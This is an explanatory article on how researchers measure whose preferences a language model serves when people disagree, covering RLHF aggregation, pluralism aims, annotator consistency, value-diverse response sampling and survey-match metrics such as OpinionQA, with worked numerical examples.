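# Measuring whose preferences a language model serves when people disagree

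## What does it mean for a model to serve people who disagree?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. Their developers then adjust them using human judgments about which answers are better. On many questions those judgments conflict. Two people may rate an answer about immigration, or about the right tone for a condolence letter, differently without either being wrong. When they do, a single quality score for the model doesn't show whose preferences it reflects.

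Researchers have proposed several metrics for how well a model serves people who disagree. Some compare a model's answers to survey questions with people's answers. Others measure how many of the viewpoints on a question a response covers, the average of people's ratings, how often people prefer one model to another, or how satisfied the least satisfied group is. A model can score well on one metric and badly on another, largely because each is based on a different idea of what it means to serve people.

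### How human judgments enter a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to turn its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, meaning that it continued the model's training on this smaller, chosen set of texts. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors also ranked between four and nine alternative answers from best to worst. OpenAI broke the rankings into pairs and used them to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. In the final stage, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model gave each a single score in place of the contractors' individual judgments, and a learning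 algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. A penalty for drifting too far from the earlier fine-tuned model limited how far the language model could exploit errors in the reward model.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers also train models on problems with checkable answers and use language models to supply feedback that once came from people. Preference training still does much to shape a model's style and manner, and people's tastes in both differ.

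An annotator, a person who judges model responses for training or evaluation, can give two kinds of judgment. A rating scores one response on its own, for example from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). A comparison records which of two responses the annotator prefers. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. Some comparison forms also ask how strong the preference is. In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. It reduced each answer to a win or loss before training the reward model, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

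Developers usually turn wins and losses into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each option one score and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend only on the difference in scores. Two options with equal scores each win half the time, and as the gap grows, the higher-scoring option's chance of winning approaches 100%. If d is A's score minus B's, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances, so scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60 of 100 annotators choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

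Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show that it still assumes each response has a single underlying score.

### What averaging loses

A gap of 0.41 can come from very different populations. All 100 annotators might find A slightly better, each picking it six times in ten, or 60 might firmly want A and 40 firmly want B. The pooled comparisons and the fitted score are the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard model assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, which in effect treats their differences as noise.

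Much of the disagreement seems to be systematic rather than noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the disagreements in human-labelled preference datasets into ten categories and traced most disagreements to causes such as underspecified requests and differences over response style. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, even though they worked from the same detailed instructions and had passed a screening test that partly measured their agreement with the researchers. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues usually paid only one contractor to label each comparison, so most of the training data cannot show whether a second person would have chosen differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether annotators' choices express stable preferences at all, which the next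 section discusses.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns from the pooled judgments of annotators who want different things. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but never reaches the reward model, notably the annotator's identity. They proved that under idealized conditions, with unlimited data and every pair of responses compared equally often, the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats an alternative. Borda count is a voting rule that depends on how many people prefer a response, but not on how much it matters to them.

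Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 users in 100 each lose one unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20 each gain ten. Mentioning it produces a net gain of 120 units, but 80 of the 100 users prefer the answer that leaves it out, so training on their comparisons steers the chatbot away from it, and more data would not change that. The researchers also proved that no procedure that uses only such comparisons, however many, can always recover the ranking by average benefit. They do not conclude that intensity should always count, since a system that catered to whoever held the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

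The final stage of training can widen the majority's lead. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that, when a population has conflicting preferences, RLHF vastly overrepresents the majority's. In theory, the optimal trained model multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one, where β is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the 60/40 split, a starting model that produces A and B equally often, and β at 0.1, the odds of A become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model produces A about 98% of the time. It would reproduce the 60/40 split only with β at 1.

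If everyone is to use the same model, their judgments have to be combined somehow, and little is lost where people want roughly the same thing. The dispute is over whether any method of combining them can be neutral. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that none can, by analogy with Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining people's rankings of options. The paper concedes that the theorem's formal conditions do not carry over to reward models. More concretely, it argues that losses accumulate, so a user in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style gets a model that fits badly in all three respects. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) adds that a single reward signal always contains an implicit weighting of the people behind it, even if the developers never discussed weights.

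Ouyang and colleagues accepted part of this criticism of their own method. They wrote that fitting the average preference may be undesirable where annotators disagree, and that for text that disproportionately affects a minority group, it might be better to give that group's annotators more weight. In Liu and colleagues' statistical framing, somebody has to decide, before fitting a richer model, whether the target is an average utility, a subgroup's utility, an individual's utility or some robust compromise. Recruiting a more varied set of annotators doesn't settle the matter either. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) observes that a method designed for diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one.

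### Two choices behind every metric

To measure whether a model serves people who disagree, researchers have to decide what the model should do with the disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, named the options, and most later work uses those terms. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the options with a question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented population, 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access.

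*Overton pluralism* is the aim of presenting the whole range of reasonable views on a question in one response. A response about car-free streets would set out all three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They see giving advice as the main use of Overton pluralism, since a confident, one-sided reply can sway the reader. Somebody still has to decide which views count as reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance.

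*Steerable pluralism* means that the model adapts faithfully to a specified perspective. If someone tells it to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should reason about the streets from that priority. This suits personal assistants and writing tools. But it is hard to decide which perspectives to permit, and a broad label, such as a nationality, may lead the model to stereotype the people in that group.

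*Distributional pluralism* means that the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Over many runs, half its replies would favour the broad expansion, 30% the exemptions and 20% the present arrangement. Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents need this. It is less obviously useful to a person who asks once and gets one view. The model would also express harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. It is unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

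These aims can conflict. A model that reproduces a 50/30/20 split shows most users only one of the three positions. Setting out all three in every reply would avoid this but would not reproduce the split. Sorensen and colleagues therefore treat the aims as suited to different uses and doubt that a single model can satisfy them all.

The other decision concerns the reference population, the people whose preferences a metric takes as its standard. Wu and Bodhwani pair each aim with a type of reference, which can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as an age band. They insist on the pairing because success at one level does not guarantee success at another. In a hypothetical population made up of two equal groups, 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour option A. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts 50% overall, which matches the whole population,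 but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. An overall score would not reveal the error. Finer groups are not always better, though, because each subdivision leaves fewer respondents and so a noisier standard.

Published work covers these combinations unevenly. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and found 29 that specified both an aim and an empirical reference population clearly enough to classify. Some works fell under several combinations, so the 29 yielded 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and 4 for Overton pluralism. All four Overton entries used a whole population as the reference. Under the review's criteria, no work had tested whether responses cover the range of views held within a particular country or subgroup. The counts describe the works the two reviewers selected, so they are weak evidence about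 the whole field.

Often the reference population is whoever took part. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and the prompts came largely from customers the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to these people's preferences and not to "human values" in general.

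Average ratings, win rates (how often people prefer a given response or model in head-to-head comparisons) and worst-group satisfaction (the average rating from the group that rates the model lowest) don't require a model to behave in any particular way. It may show the range of views or pick a side, as long as people like the result. The value judgment is in how the metric combines their reactions. Wu and Bodhwani separate describing what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it: an estimate of public opinion should preserve the true share of each view, while a tool for deliberation may intentionally give neglected arguments more room, and a policy built around fairness may favour the worst-served group. The same model may not be best for all of these purposes.

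### The school-phone example

An invented example illustrates the differences. Of 100 people, 60 want schools to ban phones all day, 30 want a ban only during lessons, and 10 want no ban. They all ask a chatbot what schools should do about phones without stating their own position, so the chatbot can't adapt its answer to each person's view.

Three models are available. Model P always argues for the full ban. Model Q picks one position at random for each reply and argues for it, choosing the full ban 60% of the time, the lessons-only ban 30% and no ban 10%. Model R presents the cases for the full ban and the lessons-only ban in every reply, but omits the case for no ban.

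People rate each reply from 1 to 5. A reply that argues for one position gets a 5 from those who hold it and a 1 from everyone else. R's two-sided reply gets a 4 from each of the two groups whose views it includes and a 2 from the group it leaves out. The models also answer a multiple-choice survey with the three positions as options. In the survey, R has to choose one position instead of presenting two, and it picks the lessons-only ban.

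| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of a reply | Full ban only | One position, drawn at 60/30/10 | Full ban and lessons-only ban |
| Rating from the 60 (full ban) | 5 | 5 if the reply argues for a full ban, otherwise 1 | 4 |
| Rating from the 30 (lessons only) | 1 | 5 if the reply argues for lessons only, otherwise 1 | 4 |
| Rating from the 10 (no ban) | 1 | 5 if the reply argues for no ban, otherwise 1 | 2 |
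| Survey answer | Full ban | 60/30/10 across the options | Lessons only |

P resembles a model whose preference training has amplified a majority. Q meets the distributional aim exactly, and R comes closest to the Overton aim but still leaves out one person in ten. Each model comes first on at least one metric and last on at least one other.

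## Do annotators' choices record real preferences?

Every metric for how well a model serves people uses their own responses as its standard. If those responses don't reflect what people want, a model can match them closely without serving anyone. Responses can fail to reflect preferences when people have no preference on the question asked, or when none of the available options satisfies the preference they have.

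### Answers without preferences

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have put great effort into combining preferences but little into checking whether annotators' answers are preferences at all. It draws on survey research and psychology to sort those answers into four kinds.

*Non-attitudes* are answers from people who have no opinion but reply anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The term comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on many policy issues, many respondents' answers barely correlated with their answers to the same question at another time. Chatbot ratings contain similar cases. One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

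*Constructed preferences* are judgments that people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They may be sincere, but a change of wording or mood can produce a different one. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. One annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Psychologists have also found that people sometimes choose A over B but rate B higher, so a metric based on ratings and one based on comparisons can give different results even for a single person.

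*Measurement artefacts* arise when something goes wrong with the task. In one case, a chatbot just repeated the user's message. An annotator scored this reply 1 the first time and 47 the second, presumably because they didn't read it properly the second time.

*Genuine preferences* reflect a person's values or tastes. They should stay roughly the same over time and when the question is reworded, fit the person's related views, and predict what the person actually chooses. They need not be fully settled.

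In the school-phone example, suppose that 30 of the 100 people have no view about phones in schools and pick one of the three positions at random, so that each position gets ten of them. Of the other 70, 50 firmly want the full ban, 20 firmly want the lessons-only ban and nobody wants to go without a ban. The totals are still 60, 30 and 10. Model R, which leaves out the case for no ban, would appear to fail one person in ten, although no one actually holds that view. Asking everyone again later would produce about the same totals, but only about three of the ten people who had chosen "no ban" would choose it again, which would reveal the non-attitudes.

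### Testing for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests based on the idea that someone with a genuine preference should answer similarly whenever the substance of the question is the same.

| Test | What the annotator does | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Judges the same item again later | Non-attitudes |
| Framing | Judges the same request in different words | Constructed preferences |
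| Order | Compares the same two responses in reverse order | Hurried or careless answering |
| Cross-item | Judges different items that involve the same value | No coherent position, or one that is still forming |

For the first three tests, an annotator's score is the share of repeated items on which their two answers match. On a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues count answers within 15 points of each other as a match. When the choice is between two responses, someone who answers at random will match about half the time. For the cross-item test, the score is the correlation between a person's answers.

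For the simplest version, the researchers suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their earlier answer. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

None of the four tests can detect when annotators understand the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third may look for practical steps. Each can get a perfect consistency score by sticking to their own reading, yet their ratings measure three different things. Psychometricians call this a failure of measurement invariance. To find it, researchers have to compare annotators, for example by checking whether members of different groups answer an item differently even when they are alike on the quality being measured. They can also interview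 annotators about how they understood the instructions. Consistency also doesn't reveal deliberate misreporting, since a person can misreport the same way each time.

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a developer might personalize the model if people want different things, but should fix the instructions if people only read them differently. These two cases may be hard to tell apart in practice. Someone may take "helpful" to mean supportive because they want support from a chatbot, and a stricter definition would then remove a real difference from the data.

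### How inconsistent are annotators?

The researchers looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. One was PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people scored chatbots' replies. They searched it for cases where one annotator had rated nearly identical material more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs (about 20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. But only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical replies. In most of the rest, the annotator seems to have rated two different replies to the same message, which may have deserved different scores. Even an identical reply can seem better or worse depending on the alternatives shown beside it.

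The researchers classified only the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the message, reply and model were all the same. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artefacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. Since they selected these pairs for being inconsistent, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general. The proportions also provide little evidence about disagreements over values, because 26 of the pairs involved greetings, thanks or factual questions and only four involved value-laden topics. The researchers classified three of those four as constructed preferences and none as non-attitudes.

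The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains 100 people's ratings of the same 150 chatbot requests, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar requests. They found seven usable pairs of requests, and one researcher judged that three of these asked for the same thing in different words. For those three, 70.8% of the 281 pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

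That pair of requests also received different average ratings, 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other. If the requests are equivalent, the wording influenced the group as a whole and not just a few careless people. Adding more annotators would not remove an effect that pushes most people the same way, because averaging tends to cancel only random errors. This undermines a common defence of current practice, that inconsistencies cancel out once there are enough annotators.

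Even random errors distort measures of disagreement. If people answer partly at random, they will seem more divided than they are, and win rates will move closer to 50%.

### What does a consistency filter remove?

One remedy for unreliable annotators is to drop them. Ghafouri and colleagues tested how this would affect the harm labels in PluriHarms. For each request, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 points as the threshold. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

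The detailed results in Li and colleagues' appendix suggest a smaller effect. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The headline figure of 18.7% apparently combines the two, for a total of 28 labels. If so, the filter itself changed 17 labels, or about 11%. Some labels would probably flip with any half of the annotators, because the researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline requests.

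The more consistent half also rated requests as more harmful, by an average of 13.19 points. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

This filter also may not measure reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues had no repeated items to use, so they grouped the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect in a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone whose ratings vary as much within themes as across them gets a ratio near 1 and counts as inconsistent. But Li and colleagues had designed the requests to range from benign to clearly harmful. A careful annotator who judged each request by its severity could therefore look inconsistent, while one who gave every request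 about children a high rating would look reliable.

The evidence doesn't suggest that such a filter would remove any particular demographic group. In a statistical model of 97 of the annotators, characteristics such as age, race, income, religion and politics explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent they were. But a group that makes up 5% of the population would have only about five members in a sample this small, so the study could easily miss an effect on them.

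The filter would mostly remove people with more permissive judgments, since the correlation between people's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. Li and colleagues found that annotators who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower harm ratings, but annotators' traits on their own explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. A developer who compared annotators' demographics before and after filtering might therefore see little change. The developer would also have to compare their opinions to notice that the standard of harm had become stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering on these measures produces better reward models.

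### Choosing from a narrow menu

Even a perfectly consistent annotator can only choose among the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a model produces four secular replies, an annotator who wanted a religious one will still pick one of the four, perhaps for its tone, and the data will not record the preference for a religious reply, which mattered most to that annotator.

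To find out how often this happens, the researchers, most of them at Meta, compared people's preferences with the responses of 21 language models. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 adults, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose one of four responses to each.

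All four responses came from Meta's Llama 3.3 model, and one was its default answer. The researchers picked the other three by hand from answers the model had written to reflect different values. Two of these represented opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced between them. For 70% of the requests, the dimension was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family and authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as individual autonomy and tolerance.

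Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 1 if the chosen response was secular-rational (or self-expression), 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional (or survival). They averaged these scores to get each person's position on a dimension. Positions varied widely within every country, but the countries looked much alike. The researchers suggest this is because everyday requests differ from the questions about God, abortion and national pride on which Inglehart and Welzel based the dimensions.

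The 21 models answered the same requests freely. GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge (a language model that scores responses in place of people), decided which side of the balanced response each answer fell on. The judge matched the hand labels 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly all the models favoured secular-rational and self-expression values. This tendency was slightly weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

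The study's main result is that the models' English responses matched only 41% of human preference scores. The researchers calculated this by taking the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. For instance, if the lowest model scores were 0.6 and 0.5, a person who scored 0.7 and 0.9 would count as matched, but a person who scored 0.7 and 0.4 would not.

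This measures how much the models' range of values overlaps with people's, not how many people the models satisfy. The two minimums can come from different models, so a person can count as matched without being close to any model. Someone just below a minimum counts as unmatched even if a model's values are very close to theirs.

The calculation also leaves out every case in which a person chose Llama's default answer. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, so many evidently liked the kind of answer that models already give. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave people two options on that side and only one on the other. Including the default shifted people's scores towards self-expression, although a substantial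 share in every country remained on the survival side.

The exclusion leaves few choices per person. On average, about 14 of the 20 requests concerned the two dimensions, so removing 61% of the choices leaves an American participant with five or six, or fewer than three for each dimension. People who picked at random among the three value-based responses would also have widely scattered scores centred on "balanced", which is roughly the pattern the researchers found. Repeating items could separate lasting differences in values from chance. Some other evidence suggests that the differences are real. In an exploratory study, the researchers invited about 200 people per country to write the responses they would have preferred, and these two dimensions stood out as ones on which people differed.

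### Offering a wider choice

Developers of preference datasets usually collect candidate responses by asking one or more models the same question several times, independently. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more random, varies the wording but not necessarily the values expressed. Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four responses this way at a high temperature. Averaged across models, only 15% of the sets included any response expressing traditional values, and 30% included any expressing survival values.

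Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither. For example, when a user said they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, GPT-4o's four independent answers all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, some welcomed the break and others encouraged the user to get back to work.

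The researchers then tested whether a model could learn a given set of values from the wider choices. They took requests from PRISM, had GPT-4o pick the response in each set that best fitted a target value, and trained Llama models on the picks. They trained the smaller model towards traditional values with direct preference optimization and compared it with its original version. The trained model won 49% of comparisons when the candidate responses used in training were independent answers from one model, 56% when they were PRISM's original candidates from 21 models, and 81% when they were negatively correlated candidates from a single model.

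Most other combinations of value and training method also improved. An exception was showing the smaller model examples of survival-oriented answers without any training, which worked less well with the new candidates (43%) than with PRISM's originals (49%). Because GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, the experiment shows that wider sets of candidates make a value easier to learn, but does not show that real annotators' choices would teach it equally well.

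Zhang and colleagues used the technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses, which shows how opinion divides on a single question. The annotators are less representative than the survey participants. They needed some English, tended to be well educated and, in India, were 69% male. The researchers also provide subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or politics.

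Giving annotators a wider choice of responses doesn't measure their preferences neutrally either. Four in ten sets still had no traditional response, and which responses appear depends on how the model represents "diverse values". Responses written to differ also tend to divide people more than the similar ones a model usually produces, so the amount of disagreement in a dataset depends partly on the options and partly on the people.

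### How common is disagreement?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments of every item, far more than most preference datasets contain, to see how much people disagree. They took 50 open-ended prompts from a collection of real users' requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. For each prompt, annotators rated 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs, for a total of 31,250 judgments.

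The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when people divide evenly among the options. Most comparisons had entropy towards the high end, and for some pairs annotators divided almost evenly among all the options. The ratings showed a similar pattern. When comparing responses, annotators could mark a preference as strong or weak, so some of the disagreement may be about how much better a response was rather than which one was better.

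High entropy in annotators' choices can mean that their preferences conflict or that they have none, because 25 people choosing at random would also produce it. The models gave very similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most were variations on "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Annotators comparing two river metaphors may have had little reason to prefer either. Community Alignment's more varied responses reduce that problem, but they don't show whether its annotators would make the same choices again.

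Jiang and colleagues also compared the human ratings with scores from language models, reward models and LLM judges. These automated scores followed the average human rating less closely on the responses that people disagreed about most. Part of this difference may be statistical. Responses that divide people tend to have middling average ratings, and when those averages are close together, even a good scorer is likely to rank some responses in a different order. Even so, a reward model may score one contested response higher than another that people rate just as highly on average, and training would then push the language model towards the higher-scored response.

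## How closely do a model's answers match a survey of the population?

Opinion surveys avoid some of the problems with annotators' choices. Professionals write the questions, the respondents are a sample of a known population, and the options don't depend on what a model generated. Researchers can put the same questions to a model and measure its survey match, or how close the distribution of its answers is to the distribution of people's answers (called distributional alignment in the literature). Survey match fits the aim of distributional pluralism, which is for a model to give each answer as often as a population does. But surveys also record some non-attitudes, and a model that matches a survey perfectly reproduces those too.

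### From a survey question to a score

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version of the metric. It uses OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to family life, taken from 15 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. The surveys date from 2017–2021, according to *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). OpinionQA also breaks down the survey answers by 60 demographic groups, based on 12 attributes such as age, religion and party.

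1. The researchers calculate the share of respondents who gave each answer, using Pew's weights to correct for people the sample over- or under-represents.
2. They give the model the same question, with a letter for each option and the options in the survey's order.
3. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The researchers record the probabilities of the option letters and ignore everything else.
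4. They set aside any "refused" option and normalize the rest, dividing each probability by their total so that they sum to 1.
5. They measure the distance between the model's distribution and the people's, and convert it to a score between 0 and 1.

In the school-phone example, suppose a model gives the letter for a full ban a probability of 0.36, the lessons-only ban 0.18, no ban 0.06 and "refused" 0.20. The remaining 0.20 goes to text that isn't an option letter. The three positions total 0.60, and dividing each probability by that total gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as the shares among the 100 people. The researchers compare refusals separately.

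The distance is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least probability mass times distance that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. One step is the gap between neighbouring options. A shortcut gives the same result: at each boundary between neighbouring options, take the total share up to that point in each distribution, find the difference, and add up the differences. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, when all the people are at one end of the scale and the model is at the other. The score is therefore

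score = average over questions of [1 − WD/(N − 1)]

where WD is the Wasserstein distance. If the last option is a hedge such as "neither", Santurkar and colleagues place it at the midpoint of the others.

The options are ordered full ban, lessons-only ban, no ban. The running total of people's answers is 0.6 after the first option and 0.9 after the second. The three models score as follows.

- Model P always answers "full ban", so its running totals are 1 and 1. The distance is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the score is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.
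- Model Q answers in the proportions 60/30/10. The distance is 0, and the score is 1.00.
- Model R always answers "lessons only", so its running totals are 0 and 1. The distance is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the score is 1 − 0.7/2 = 0.65.

R comes last because it has to pick one position in the survey. The calculation excludes the two-sided replies that 90 of the 100 people rate 4 out of 5.

These scores mean little unless we compare them with what a trivial guess would score on the same questions. A model that ignored the question and gave each of the three options equal probability would score 0.75, the same as P. Although the scale runs from 0 to 1, the worst possible model, which always answered "no ban", would still score 0.25.

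### Why the order of the answers matters

Total variation distance is simpler, but it ignores the order of the options. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which equals the share of answers that would have to change for them to match. In an example from Santurkar and colleagues, every person answers "a great deal", one model always answers "a fair amount", and another always answers "not at all". Total variation is 1 for both models, although the first is much closer to the people. On a four-point scale, the Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3.

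Jensen–Shannon divergence also ignores the order of the answer options. To calculate it, researchers average the two distributions to get a midpoint, M. They measure how far each distribution P diverges from M by summing P × log₂(P/M) over the options, and then average the two results. The divergence runs from 0 to 1, and its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. This measure can give little weight to errors on uncommon answers. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human experts in a security survey and found high agreement on this measure. But the models gave rare options too much probability, so agreement fell sharply under a chi-square distance, which penalizes errors more heavily on rarer answers.

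| | Wasserstein distance | OpinionQA score | Total variation distance | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Model Q | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Model R | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

P ties with the even split on Wasserstein distance but does clearly worse on the other two. Wasserstein distance assumes that all steps are equal, so moving from a full ban to a lessons-only ban counts as much as moving from a lessons-only ban to no ban. It also needs ordered options. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Santurkar and colleagues treat every OpinionQA question as ordered, and it reports both kinds of distance along with their average.

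### What the first studies found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. All 60 demographic groups in the study gave answers closer to those of the US public than any model did. For most models, the gap with the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

Training on human feedback made OpenAI's models match people's answers less closely. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, much like model P, while people's answers were more spread out. It scored lower than davinci, an OpenAI model without such training, for every ideological group. The drop was smallest for liberals (0.774 to 0.721) and largest for people who were very conservative (0.772 to 0.661). The model therefore looked more liberal, even though it matched liberals' varied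 answers less closely than davinci did. All nine models matched poorly with people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

The researchers presented these scores as a way to spot failures and warned developers not to optimize for them blindly. A model that matched a population perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices, and no single set of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

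Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between a model's answers and a country's. The one model they tested, from Anthropic, came closest to the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Even there, its answers could be far more lopsided than people's. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose that answer.

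### How newer models score

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) applied OpinionQA's formula to 144 World Values Survey questions in 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average score of the eight models, at 0.862. Scores varied by country, with DeepSeek-R1's ranging from 0.786 for Egypt to 0.897 for the United States.

The two studies obtained the models' answers differently, which may explain some of the apparent improvement since 2023. Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked each model to state a percentage for every option instead of reading the probabilities it gave to the option letters. *Speak vs. Know* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, compared the two methods on three open models told to answer as a typical person from each country. Letter probabilities gave average scores of 0.765 to 0.804, and stated percentages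 gave 0.843 to 0.875. The letter probabilities were too concentrated on one or two options, while the stated percentages were spread slightly more evenly than people's real answers.

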